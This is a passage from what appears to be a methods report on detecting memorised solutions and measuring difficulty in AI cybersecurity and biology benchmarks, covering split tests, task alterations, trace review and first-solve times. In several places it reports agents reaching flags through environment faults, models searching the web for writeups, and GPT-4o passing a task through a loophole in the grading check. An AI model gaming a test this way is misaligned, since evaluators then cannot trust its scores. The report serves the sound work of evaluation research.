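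The researchers also counted partial matches, in which the model's answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each had partial matches on seven picoCTF challenges (25.9%). On the NYU challenges, the highest rate was two of 61 (3.3%). Partial matches are weaker evidence that a model has seen the flag, because flags are often phrases about the challenge with some letters replaced by digits. A model that reads a description about passwords might guess "p4ss" without having seen the flag.

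Exact recall of a long flag is hard to explain unless the model saw the flag in training, but failure to recite one is only weak evidence that it didn't. The model may need to be shown more of the original text before it can recall the flag, or it may remember only how to solve the challenge. In biology, this test works best for long written answers with unusual details, because a model that knows the subject can give a short correct answer without having seen it before.

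### Comparing leaked items with clean ones

A split test compares a model's pass rate on items whose solutions have leaked with its pass rate on clean items, for which no solution was available to the model. If the two groups are equally hard, the difference between the pass rates measures how much recall helps.

Suppose the model passes a share *b* of the clean items. It would pass the same share of the leaked items by skill alone and fail the remaining 1 − *b*. If recall rescues a fraction *r* of those failures, the pass rate on the leaked items is

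*a* = *b* + *r*(1 − *b*), which gives *r* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

With *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.50, *r* is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20. Out of 100 leaked items, the model would solve 50 unaided and pass 10 of the other 50 through recall. Recall would account for 10 of its 60 passes, or one in six. The formula does not count items on which the model recalled a solution it could have worked out anyway, which suits an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do without the leak.

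Small tests give very uncertain results. With 20 items in each group, the standard error of *a* − *b* is √(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.50 × 0.50/20), or about 0.157. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±0.31, so the true difference could be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.41. This means *r* could be anything from zero to about 0.8. Splitting Cybench's 40 challenges evenly would give groups of this size. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 190 items in each group. Running each item several times reduces the randomness of single attempts, but not the uncertainty from having few items.

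Training on leaked items can also raise a model's score on clean ones. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. The model did not improve on a related test, but that comparison is weak because it scored near chance there. An evaluator who compared the two halves of MuSR would have found *a* equal to *b* and concluded that the leak had no effect.

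#### Splitting by date

One way to form the groups is to split items by whether they date from before or after the model's knowledge cutoff, as CyberGym does with software vulnerabilities. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for CTF challenges. They entered agents in five live competitions in 2025, when no solutions to the challenges existed yet, and also ran them on 180 old challenges from the NYU collection. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones.

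If both sets were equally hard, *r* would be (0.144 − 0.063) / (1 − 0.063), about 0.09. But the old challenges come from one university's yearly competition and the live ones from five international events, which may have been harder. Benkraouda and colleagues make the same objection to comparing different challenges from before and after a cutoff. The result is consistent with recall, but a difference in difficulty could fully explain it.

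#### Splitting by whether a solution is public

Wang and colleagues split AICrypto's 150 cryptography challenges into 85 for which they found an official solution put online by the organisers and 65 for which they found none. Seventeen models attempted every challenge up to three times. The table shows results for four of the models and the total for all 17, with *r* calculated from the formula.

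| Model | Official solution online | No official solution | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1% (40 of 85) | 67.7% (44 of 65) | −0.64 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 47.1% (40 of 85) | 63.1% (41 of 65) | −0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% (17 of 85) | 29.2% (19 of 65) | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.6% (9 of 85) | 13.8% (9 of 65) | −0.04 |
| All 17 models | 27.0% (390 of 1,445) | 42.0% (464 of 1,105) | −0.26 |

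Every model did worse on the challenges with official solutions, and Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had not meaningfully raised the scores. But these results imply a negative *r*, which is impossible for a fraction of failures, so something is wrong with the comparison. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% interval on the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from −0.36 to −0.05. Most likely, the 85 challenges with official solutions were harder, perhaps because the organisers of demanding competitions publish official solutions more often.

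A difference in difficulty could hide a good deal of recall. Suppose that published solutions turned a fifth of Gemini's failures on the 85 challenges into passes. Without them it would have passed 34%, since 0.34 + 0.20 × 0.66 is about 0.47. The gap in difficulty between the groups would then be 34 points, instead of the 21 points in the scores. The results don't rule this out.

The pass rates do set an upper limit on *r*, the share of would-be failures that recall turned into passes. That share can't be higher than the model's pass rate, because even a model with no skill would then have passed more often than the tested model did. For GPT-4.1, *r* was therefore at most about 0.20, give or take sampling error. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45 of the 85 challenges in three attempts, so having an official solution online was far from a guarantee of success.

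The groups also differ less in exposure to published solutions than one would expect from their labels. A challenge without an official solution may have several writeups by players. Also, 102 of the 150 challenges date from 2024 or 2025, so some official solutions probably appeared too late to be in the models' training data. Both problems would make recall harder to detect. Researchers can't simply repeat the split on newer models either, because Wang and colleagues have published their own solutions to all 150 challenges.

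Choosing the groups at random would make them equally hard on average. *Excess Separability* recommends that test authors set aside a random share of the items before publishing the rest. Evaluators can't do this for old competition challenges, which are already public, so they need an independent measure of difficulty to match the groups.

### Changing the task

An evaluator can avoid having to match different items by testing the same item in an original and an altered version. If only the flags and names change, a script the model remembers will still work. To make the script fail, the evaluator has to change the problem itself, as with the eight-letter key for Grandmother's Cookbook, which may also make the item harder.

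Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, altered 16 Python challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. Their program rewrote the code without changing what it did. It could rename the variables and functions, or insert loops, conditions, functions and comments that had no effect. A separate tool could scramble the code by encrypting its text and compressing the whole file. The researchers checked that the original solution still worked on each version. They tested nine models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, with a total of 1,040 attempts per type of change.

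| Version of the challenges | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Inserted code of all kinds | 64.0% |
| New names and inserted code of all kinds | 55.7% |
| Scrambled code | 28.4% |

Changing the names alone made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on recognising the original names. Most of the large drops probably reflect extra work rather than lost recall. In 97.9% of the failed attempts, the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes). Only 1.1% ended with three wrong flags. With all kinds of code inserted, the models used almost twice as many commands as on the originals, many to search for the parts of the file that mattered.

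Results on the scrambled version also suggest that the models rarely recited flags. The task descriptions and flags stayed the same, so a model that had memorized a flag could have submitted it without reading the code. Three of the 16 challenges only require running a program, and the models solved these no matter how much the code had changed. Assuming they solved all three, they solved only about 12% of the other scrambled challenges.

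The experiment is a weaker test of remembered methods, because the same attack works on every version. A model that remembers the attack only has to find the right place in the code to use it. Honarvar and colleagues also chose challenges that strong models already solved reliably, so *b* may have been close to 1, leaving few failures that recall could have prevented.

Benkraouda and colleagues also used harder challenges. They took the challenges that a model had solved on its first attempt, renamed them or paraphrased their descriptions, and ran the model again. On the picoCTF challenges, the solve rate fell by at most five percentage points. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7's solve rate fell by 7.7 points with either change. The rate for Codex, an OpenAI model specialised in programming, fell by 18.8 points with new names and 12.5 with new descriptions. GPT-5's rate fell by 30 and 25 points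 respectively.

These drops may be partly or wholly due to chance, rather than to the models' reliance on familiar names and wording. The researchers selected challenges that each model had solved once, so its first score was 100% by design. A model with a 70% chance of solving each of these challenges on any attempt would score about 30 points lower on a second run, even if the challenges were unchanged. The researchers don't report rerunning the unaltered challenges, which would have shown how large a drop to expect from chance alone.

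Their flag-recall test supports this explanation. The models recited flags from picoCTF and none from the NYU collection, yet renaming hurt their performance much more on the NYU challenges. If renaming hurt performance by blocking recall, the drop should have been larger on picoCTF. The NYU challenges are harder, so the models' results on them probably vary more from run to run. Honarvar and colleagues avoided this problem by running each version five times, including the original.

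Another test changes only the instructions. Lee and colleagues told two models not to use any "pre-trained knowledge" about the challenge and to rely on their own reasoning. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute the drop largely to contamination, but a model can't switch off its memory on request. The models may instead have avoided legitimate techniques they had learned from textbooks. The drop is also small enough to be chance if we treat the attempts as independent, since the 95% interval runs from about one percentage point in favour of the new prompt to nine in favour of the original.

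The best alterations to a biology question change its correct answer, as the longer stretch of DNA did in the PCR example. An expert has to check each altered question, because a small change to an experiment can have effects that the question writer did not intend.

### Reading the trace

Except for the canary check and the flag-recall test, these methods all estimate how much recall matters over a whole set of items. The trace of a single attempt can show where the flag came from in that attempt. In August 2026, Milner and colleagues published CTF-Abacus, a procedure for this, which they applied to 1,435 attempts by six models.

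The procedure turns each trace into a numbered list of commands and their results. It then finds the first step that actually attacks the target, the first appearance of the flag and the step where the model submits it. If the flag first appears in the target's output after an attack, it counts as backed by exploitation. If it appears there before any attack, the model probably found it exposed. If it first appears in the model's reasoning, a person decides how it got there.

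Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol separately judged the steps that a program could not classify. To check the results, security researchers judged a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had produced the flag and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated.

The six models recovered 1,056 flags, and observed exploitation backed 72.9% of them. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 62% (Cybench) to 87%. Counting only the flags backed by exploitation would lower the models' scores by between 17.4% and 22.6%. That would be too strict for some easy puzzles, which a model can solve in its reasoning without running an attack.

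In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and recalled nine. They attributed one to a leak in the test environment and one to a guess, and could not decide on the last. The recalled flags are 7% of the 127 and less than 1% of all 1,056. These figures depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, because a model that remembers a flag can write a plausible derivation for it afterwards.

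The nine cases are evidence that models seldom recited flags in this experiment, but the models may still have relied on memory often. If a model writes a flag before opening the challenge's files, and no calculation could have produced it, the flag must come from memory. A remembered method usually leaves no such sign. Whether a model remembers the script for Grandmother's Cookbook or works out the trick, it opens the file, runs similar code and reads the flag from the output. CTF-Abacus would correctly record an attack in both cases, because it checks whether the model carried out an attack, not where the idea came from.

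Other trace checks have the same limit. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of hacking agents that improve their own methods during a test, looked for flags that an agent submitted before doing any real work on the target. Successful runs generally did not show this pattern, and even single-pass runs typically used hundreds of thousands of tokens. The paper notes that this can't rule out earlier exposure to writeups. *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that agents drew on techniques from their training data, much as human researchers do, and did not recite whole exploits, but it does not claim to rule out memorisation in every case.

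Sometimes a trace shows that the model remembered a method, because the model names the challenge or uses a detail that appears in the writeup but not in any file it has opened. A trace can also be evidence against recall. In one ExploitBench run, Claude Mythos Preview carried out an attack that two experts had discussed privately and rejected as too complex. If no one else had considered it, the model could not have read about it.

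Comparing the model's answer with the published one might reveal more about whether the model recalled it. In *ExploitGym*, a judge model reads each successful trace and rejects attempts that reproduce a known public exploit. This works only if the judge can recognise the exploit, and it may miss one that the model remembered and rewrote.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how closely agents' repairs to vulnerable software matched the developers' historical patches. Its score compares the lines added or removed, along with the surrounding program logic, and ignores comments and the wording of messages. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were extremely similar or identical to the original. In one example, Codex added the same check in the same place as the developers had, with a slightly different error message.

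Similarity alone doesn't prove recall. If a program reads past the end of a list, most competent programmers will add a length check just before the faulty line. The agents produced close matches more often than the underlying models did on their own. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the code helped the models recall the patch, but it could equally have helped them work out the repair. A better test would compare similarity on old flaws with similarity on flaws that developers repaired after the model's cutoff. If similarity were just as high on the later repairs, recall would not be needed to explain it.

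To make copying harder, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same software and changed the code around them. The three best agents still stopped the original crash in more than 97% of these tasks, so they did not need to copy the old patch word for word. Only about half of their repairs passed stricter tests of whether the program withstood other harmful inputs and still worked properly. This drop reflects poor repairs more than an inability to recall the old patch.

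### What an outside evaluator needs from a developer

Outside evaluators can alter a task, ask for a flag without the files and read traces from their own tests. To divide items reliably into leaked and clean ones, they need information that only the developer has:

- **The knowledge cutoff for each stage of training.** A developer may fine-tune a model on newer data than it used in the initial training. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so a cutoff for the initial training alone would not have revealed the leak.
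- **The sources included at each stage.** For hacking tests, these include CTFtime, copies of benchmarks on GitHub and exploit collections. For biology, they include protocol sites and question sets. The developer should also say whether it generated practice tasks from any of them, because rewritten solutions can escape a text search.
- **The overlap searches and their thresholds.** The evaluator needs to know which tests the developer searched for, how long a match had to be, and what the developer deleted. It should get the results for each item, since a percentage of documents doesn't show which items leaked. For biology questions, the search should cover the source protocols as well as the questions.
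- **The canary hits.** The developer should list the strings it searched for and the number of documents that contained each one before any filtering. A count of zero after filtering shows only that the filter removed the strings.

*K2-Horizon* reports its search method, match length and the highest match rates. But its table of removed documents leaves out two datasets whose clean-up was unfinished, including the one with the highest rate. An evaluator could use these figures to decide which tests need a closer look, but not to calculate *r*, which requires a list of the leaked items.

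## First-solve times as a measure of difficulty

An evaluator who compares leaked challenges with clean ones needs to know whether the two groups are equally hard. One possible measure from past competitions is the first-solve time, the time from a challenge's release to the first correct submission by any team. Organisers often reward the first solve, which players call "first blood", with extra points or a prize, so strong teams have a reason to hurry.

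### Cybench and its times

Organisers also give each challenge a number of points, which earlier collections such as NYU CTF Bench use as a measure of difficulty. But organisers set the points before anyone has played the challenge. Zhang and colleagues chose first-solve times for Cybench because they show what teams did in a real competition, rather than how hard the organisers or the benchmark's developers expected the challenges to be.

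| Competition | Tasks | Challenges published | Teams | First-solve times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, Cyber Apocalypse | 17 | March 2024 | 4,493 | 2 minutes to 6 h 8 min |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | October 2022 to August 2023 | 981 | 11 minutes to 24 h 54 min |
| Glacier | 9 | November 2023 | 831 | 5 minutes to 2 h 39 min |
| HKCert | 2 | February 2023 | over 500 | 32 and 52 minutes |

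In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, with at most 15 steps per attempt. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed seven (17.5%). The models failed all 232 attempts at tasks with first-solve times above 11 minutes. They did much better on the shorter tasks. The paper states that most attempts at those tasks succeeded, but its results table shows 31 passes in 88 attempts (35%).

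The 11-minute limit depended partly on the set-up. The British and American institutes tested a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with up to 100 steps per attempt. It averaged 26.5%, and the longest task it solved had a first-solve time of 75 minutes.

Scores then rose quickly. In November 2025, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) cited a score of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a score of 100% on 35 of the tasks, with ten attempts at each, and left out the other five because of infrastructure limits. A summary of that report on the site hugobowne lists 89% for Opus 4.5, up from 82%. Part of the difference may be because Anthropic had since corrected grading errors in which its software marked correct submissions as wrong.

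Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the leading models. Other testers have the same problem with public tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a founder of the security firm Armadin as saying that the firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. When models solve nearly every task, first-solve times can't separate them either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that several nearly saturated benchmarks did not show how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

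### Using the times to weight results

A pass rate counts a 2-minute task as much as a 24-hour one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that weights each task by the base-2 logarithm of its first-solve time in minutes. A 2-minute task has a weight of 1, an 8-minute task has a weight of 3, and Robust CBC, the longest task, has a weight of about 10.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate is 17.5%, but its weighted score is 8.4% because it passed only short tasks.

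The logarithm keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result. Robust CBC makes up 2.5% of the unweighted score and about 5% of the log-weighted score. It would make up 29% if tasks were weighted by minutes instead.

An evaluator can also report the passes in each time band, the longest task solved, or a curve of success against time. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, fitted such curves with a method that METR, a research non-profit, had developed for software tasks. The method assumes that a model's chance of passing falls smoothly as the logarithm of the human time rises:

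P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(log₂ *t* − *h*)))

Here *t* is the human time in minutes, *k* sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the logarithm of the time at which the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The values of *k* and *h* are those that best fit the model's passes and failures. Peters estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take humans about six minutes. Only Cybench, one of the five collections in the study, had first-solve times, so Peters estimated the times for the other four, mostly with an AI model's help.

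#### A ten-task example

Suppose a test has ten challenges, and each first-solve time is twice the one before: about 2, 5, 9, 19, 38 and 75 minutes, then 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 hours. A model attempts each challenge once. It passes the first four, fails the 38-minute challenge, passes the 75-minute one and fails the rest.

Now suppose the model also read a writeup of the 20-hour challenge during training and solves that challenge from memory. Everything else stays the same.

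| Measure | Without the recalled pass | With the recalled pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 60% |
| Score weighted by log₂ of the time | 30% | 48% |
| Passes above 3 hours | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Longest challenge solved | 75 minutes | 20 hours |
| Time at which the curve crosses 50% | about 53 minutes | about 2 h 10 min |
| Time at which the curve crosses 80% | about 25 minutes | about 14 minutes |

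One pass raises the longest time solved by a factor of 16. It raises the 50% point by a factor of about 2.4, because the other nine results still pull the curve towards shorter times. On a test with more challenges, a single recalled pass would raise the 50% point less.

A pass among the long challenges lowers the 80% point. It makes difficulty seem to matter less, so the fitted curve flattens and the model's estimated chance on short challenges falls. An evaluator who reported only the 80% point would wrongly conclude that the model had become weaker. Reporting the passes by band avoids this and shows readers where the odd result is.

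None of these measures removes the pass the model got by recalling a solution. If the model had recalled four long solutions instead of one, the curve would have moved much further, and it would not show which passes were genuine.

### What a surprising pass says about leakage

Without the recalled pass, the fitted curve in the example gives the model a 0.3% chance of solving the 20-hour challenge. A pass that far above a model's usual range is a good reason to read the trace to find out where the flag came from, as Milner and colleagues did for Cybench and three other collections. This use of first-solve times is an inference from how the measure works, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Peters tested whether surprising passes are recalled more often than ordinary ones.

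Such a pass could also mean that the model is unusually good at one type of problem, that the challenge is easier than its first-solve time suggests, or that the test is faulty. While building Cybench, Zhang and colleagues saw an agent access a task's server directly with a single command, because the agent and the server ran on the same machine. Another agent read the flag from data left in a cache during set-up. They fixed both faults.

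First-solve time does not correct for recall. It measures how long people took to find a solution, and a model that remembers the writeup doesn't have to find it. An idea that took the first team a day to find may fit into one sentence. A notoriously hard challenge may also attract more writeups than an easy one, which would make its solution easier to remember, though this too is an inference. A recalled solution to a 2-minute challenge would go unnoticed, because any competent model should solve it anyway.

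In Cybench, the hardest tasks also tend to be the oldest. The four from SekaiCTF 2022 have a median first-solve time of about five and a half hours, while the 17 newest, from Hack The Box, have a median of 42 minutes. Training data that ends in mid-2023 could include solutions to the SekaiCTF tasks but not the Hack The Box tasks. A model that had memorized those solutions would look strong on hard problems.

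The 2024 results show no sign of this. All seven models with a published knowledge cutoff had training data from well after October 2022, yet none of the eight models passed any of the four SekaiCTF 2022 tasks. Having the solutions in the training data was evidently not enough for models that weak to solve the tasks. This supports the view that the 11-minute limit reflected the models' skill. The 2024 results are little help in judging a model from late 2026, which is far better at carrying out a remembered solution and could have trained on solutions to all 40 tasks.

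Peters thought many of the tasks in the five collections were almost certainly in the models' training data, and warned that this could inflate the time horizons. There was no way to correct for this from the curve alone. Peters also caught models searching the web for writeups several times before restricting their network access.

### The fastest team's time is not a person's working time

Suppose 800 teams enter a competition that includes the puzzle Grandmother's Cookbook. Three members of one team work on it together and submit the first correct flag after ten minutes. The first-solve time is ten minutes, although the three did half an hour of work between them. If all the good teams had started with harder challenges that carry more points, the first correct flag might have arrived after five hours, and this easy puzzle would have looked like one of the hardest in the competition.

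The first-solve time is also the best team's time rather than a typical expert's. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised this objection, and Peters agreed. Peters had used first-solve times to guide time estimates for other CTF challenges, so those estimates were affected too. This could help explain why the 50% point was only six minutes for hacking, compared with about an hour for METR's software tasks, which were timed with ordinary professional developers.

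Measuring difficulty by the median participant's time instead of the first-solve time gives a much higher figure. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) opened two competitions to AI teams in the same period and concluded that agents could reliably solve challenges that take the median human participant up to an hour. Some of the gap between an hour and six minutes probably comes from better agents, because outside teams competed for prize money to build them, whereas Peters allowed at most 25 tool calls per task. But the fastest of several hundred teams will usually be much quicker than the median participant, so the choice of measure must account for a good part of the gap.

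First-solve times depend partly on turnout because they record only the fastest team. The fastest of Hack The Box's 4,493 teams would probably beat the fastest of Glacier's 831 on the same challenge, even if the average team were equally good in both competitions. Times from different competitions are therefore only roughly comparable, and Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

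The records they used for first-solve times varied by competition. Hack The Box's website did not list first solves, so they took the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. Another team may have solved a particular challenge sooner, so these 17 times are upper limits. For SekaiCTF and Glacier, they used automatic announcements on the chat service Discord. SekaiCTF had released its challenges in waves, so they measured each time from that challenge's release.

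HKCert also released challenges in waves, but did not record which challenge was in which wave. Its organisers announced the first solves of the challenge MOTP 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. Zhang and colleagues assumed that MOTP was in the second wave, released at the four-hour mark, because the organisers had labelled it easy and the first solves came soon after that release. They therefore recorded a first-solve time of 52 minutes. If MOTP had been open from the start, the correct time would be more than five times as long.

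Challenges that are quick for people can also be hard for models. All eight models failed Urgent, a forensics task that the first team solved in four minutes, but all eight solved Dynastic, a cryptography task that took the first team nine minutes. First-solve times are a better measure of difficulty for a large group of tasks than for any single task. This is another reason to give little weight to the longest task a model solved.

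### When the teams use AI

A first-solve time is a human baseline only if people solved the challenge. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams at DiceCTF 2026 openly credited their AI agents after being the first to solve several medium-difficulty challenges. At recent qualifying events, AI-assisted teams solved some cryptography challenges faster than the researchers think a person could. These are experienced players' accounts rather than measurements of solve times across events. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found that in Carnegie Mellon University's student competition data, the median first-solve time for hard challenges was only five minutes in 2026.

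A longer record comes from Hack The Box, where users also compete to be the first to solve each new practice machine. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) collected data on how long it took someone to first take full control of each of 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. These times fell by about 16.5% a year. The median for easy machines was 55 minutes before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 29 minutes afterwards. For the hardest tier, the median fell from more than 15 hours to about five hours, though the later figure is based on only 15 machines.

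The paper considers larger turnout, more published writeups and better conventional tools as explanations for the decline, and argues that AI fits the pattern best. The before-and-after comparison is weak support for that. A steady decline of 16.5% a year would more than halve the times between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one. The medians for easy, medium and hard machines fell by 47%, 32% and 27% respectively, which is less than that, so they don't show that the decline sped up after ChatGPT. The paper describes its finding as a correlation.

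Hack The Box also runs a yearly competition for company teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* gives the median time of all recorded solves, measured from the start of the event:

| Year | Median time to a solve |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 26.1 hours |
| 2025 | 16.3 hours |
| 2026 | 13.8 hours |

These figures are not first-solve times, but the following changes would affect both. The number and mix of challenges changed over the period. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the participants, their preparation and their tools also changed, and that the data cannot separate these causes. Seventeen of the top 25 teams in 2026 had an agent account, but agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags. That is too few to explain the fall directly, though people could also have used AI from their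 own accounts.

A competition that Hack The Box held in November 2025 is more informative, because human-only teams and teams with AI attempted the same challenges. Help Net Security reports that the best teams with AI worked three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams. Only one team, a human-only one, finished all 36 challenges, and the best team with AI solved 32. The teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference in speed may come from other differences between the teams. But if teams this fast enter an ordinary competition, they will set many of the first-solve times.

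Cybench's first-solve times are probably still close to what people would take without AI. Its SekaiCTF 2022 challenges came out before ChatGPT, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 could solve only the tasks with the shortest times. Evaluators can't assume the same for a benchmark built from 2025 or 2026 challenges. If AI helped the first team, a new challenge will have a shorter first-solve time than an equally hard old one. A model that fails the new challenge then seems to have failed an easy task, and an evaluator who compares its results with those on Cybench will underrate the model.

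### Expert time estimates

AISI, the British institute, measures its own hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and experts estimated these times for the cyber results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The best models' 50% point rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, about ten times Peters' figure for the same period. The two figures don't contradict each other, because AISI used different tasks, agents and a different human baseline, but a reader who sees only "models can do tasks of this length" would badly misunderstand one of them.

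AISI later timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and used estimates for the rest. It focused on the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes when each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

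A timed expert works alone on one task, so turnout and the order of release don't affect the result. An evaluator can also forbid the expert to use AI, and can time tasks that never appeared in a competition. The drawback is a small sample. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, with few expert timings for them, and it notes that other experts could have been faster or slower. The estimated times could be wrong in either direction, much like the organisers' points that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

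The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that also used security professionals, ten in all. The study estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts about three hours. Peters planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and check them against first-solve times where these exist. This would show how much the two measures differ on the same challenges, which comparing Peters' figures with AISI's can't show.

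Measuring difficulty by expert time doesn't prevent saturation. Mythos Preview passed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, the models pass so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, because their success rate never falls far enough as tasks get longer.

First-solve times don't account for leaked answers. An expert may need 12 hours for a task, while a model that has read a published solution may need only a few minutes, but the task will still count as a 12-hour success for the model.

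## Withheld questions and newly written challenges

An evaluator can avoid leakage by using items that have no published answers. The evaluator can keep part of a question set private, write new items, enter the model in a live competition, or test it against a real system that nobody has yet broken into. These methods take more work than downloading an old benchmark, and they make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

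### Keeping part of a set private

LAB-Bench is FutureHouse's collection of biology tasks, which includes ProtocolQA. According to *LAB-Bench*, Inspect Evals' guide to running the tests, FutureHouse left a small part of the dataset it used out of the public version to keep models from training on all of it.

FutureHouse can therefore compare a model's scores on the two parts. A model that has memorised the public answer key should do worse on the withheld questions, but if the withheld part is small, only a large difference will be detectable. Suppose the withheld part had 25 ProtocolQA questions, and a model correctly answered about half of them and about half of the 108 that OpenAI used. The 95% interval on the difference would be about ±22 percentage points. The comparison could also miss a model that had memorised the source protocols, because that would help it on both parts.

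CAISI, the American centre, has its own version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. In each task, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability on a target server, and a program checks for a particular effect, such as a new file. The private tasks are only partly secret, because they use vulnerabilities that are already public. But a model can't have seen the set-up that CAISI built around each vulnerability.

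CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking gave each model a single CVE-Bench score, between 26.7% and 66.7%, and did not separate the public tasks from the private ones, so readers can't tell whether any model did better on the public tasks. CAISI's search for cheating covered 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and separate scores on so few would be very imprecise anyway.

Private tasks can also have faulty grading programs. In one task, the agent had to write a request that would send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grading program accepted this as a solution. CAISI found such passes in at least 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs, compared with looked-up solutions in 0.3% of Cybench logs.

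### When a gap shows leakage

An evaluator who measures leakage by the gap between public and withheld items has to know how large the gap would be without leakage. To find this baseline, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested 22 models on *GIM*, a set of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, before any of the problems were public. Of these, 615 are now public and 205 are withheld. Any gap between the two groups in those early results comes from difficulty or chance.

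Suppose the models averaged 60% on the public part and 56% on the withheld part. If a later model scores 75% and 61%, the gap has grown from 4 points to 14, and leakage is a likely reason. The gap can also change as models improve, for example if they approach 100% on one part before the other. Patel and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each item's difficulty from all the models' results. They can then calculate a model's ability from either part alone, and the two figures should roughly agree if no answers have leaked.

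Most tests have no such baseline, so the conclusion depends on how closely the public and withheld items match in difficulty. If a model passes 60% of the public items and 50% of the withheld ones, and the two groups are equally hard, the formula for *r* gives 0.20, as in the earlier example. With the same scores, *r* is zero if the withheld items are ten points harder, but 0.33 if they are ten points easier, because the model would then have passed only 40% of the public items unaided.

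Leaked items may be easier or harder than the others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer copies of those circulate. Models would then score higher on leaked items even if recall had no effect. In AICrypto, however, the challenges with official solutions online were apparently the harder ones.

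When paraphrased questions are harder than the originals, a lower score on them can be mistaken for evidence of contamination. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' scores on the original and paraphrased questions of four general benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a short text, even the clean comparison models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording because the paraphrases were harder. This gap was as large as the one for models trained on the test questions.

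Xiao and Cheng corrected for this by subtracting a clean model's gap. Across the benchmarks, the corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the leaked questions and was close to zero for models trained only on legitimate practice material. Without the correction, the method would have falsely indicated leakage on HellaSwag.

*Excess Separability* proposes a similar control for groups of different items. A panel of reference models, either older than the test or with checked training data, attempts every item, and the share of models that answer an item correctly measures its difficulty. The evaluator then selects items so that both groups have the same spread of difficulty. For hacking tests, a suitable panel may be hard to assemble. Models old enough to predate the test would fail nearly all the difficult challenges, so their results would not separate hard challenges from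 very hard ones.

CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why results on public and unpublished tests are hard to compare when the tests set different tasks. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test in which models fix old bugs in open-source software. CAISI's own test, PortBench, is unpublished and requires models to rewrite a program in another programming language.

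| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (withheld) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 points |

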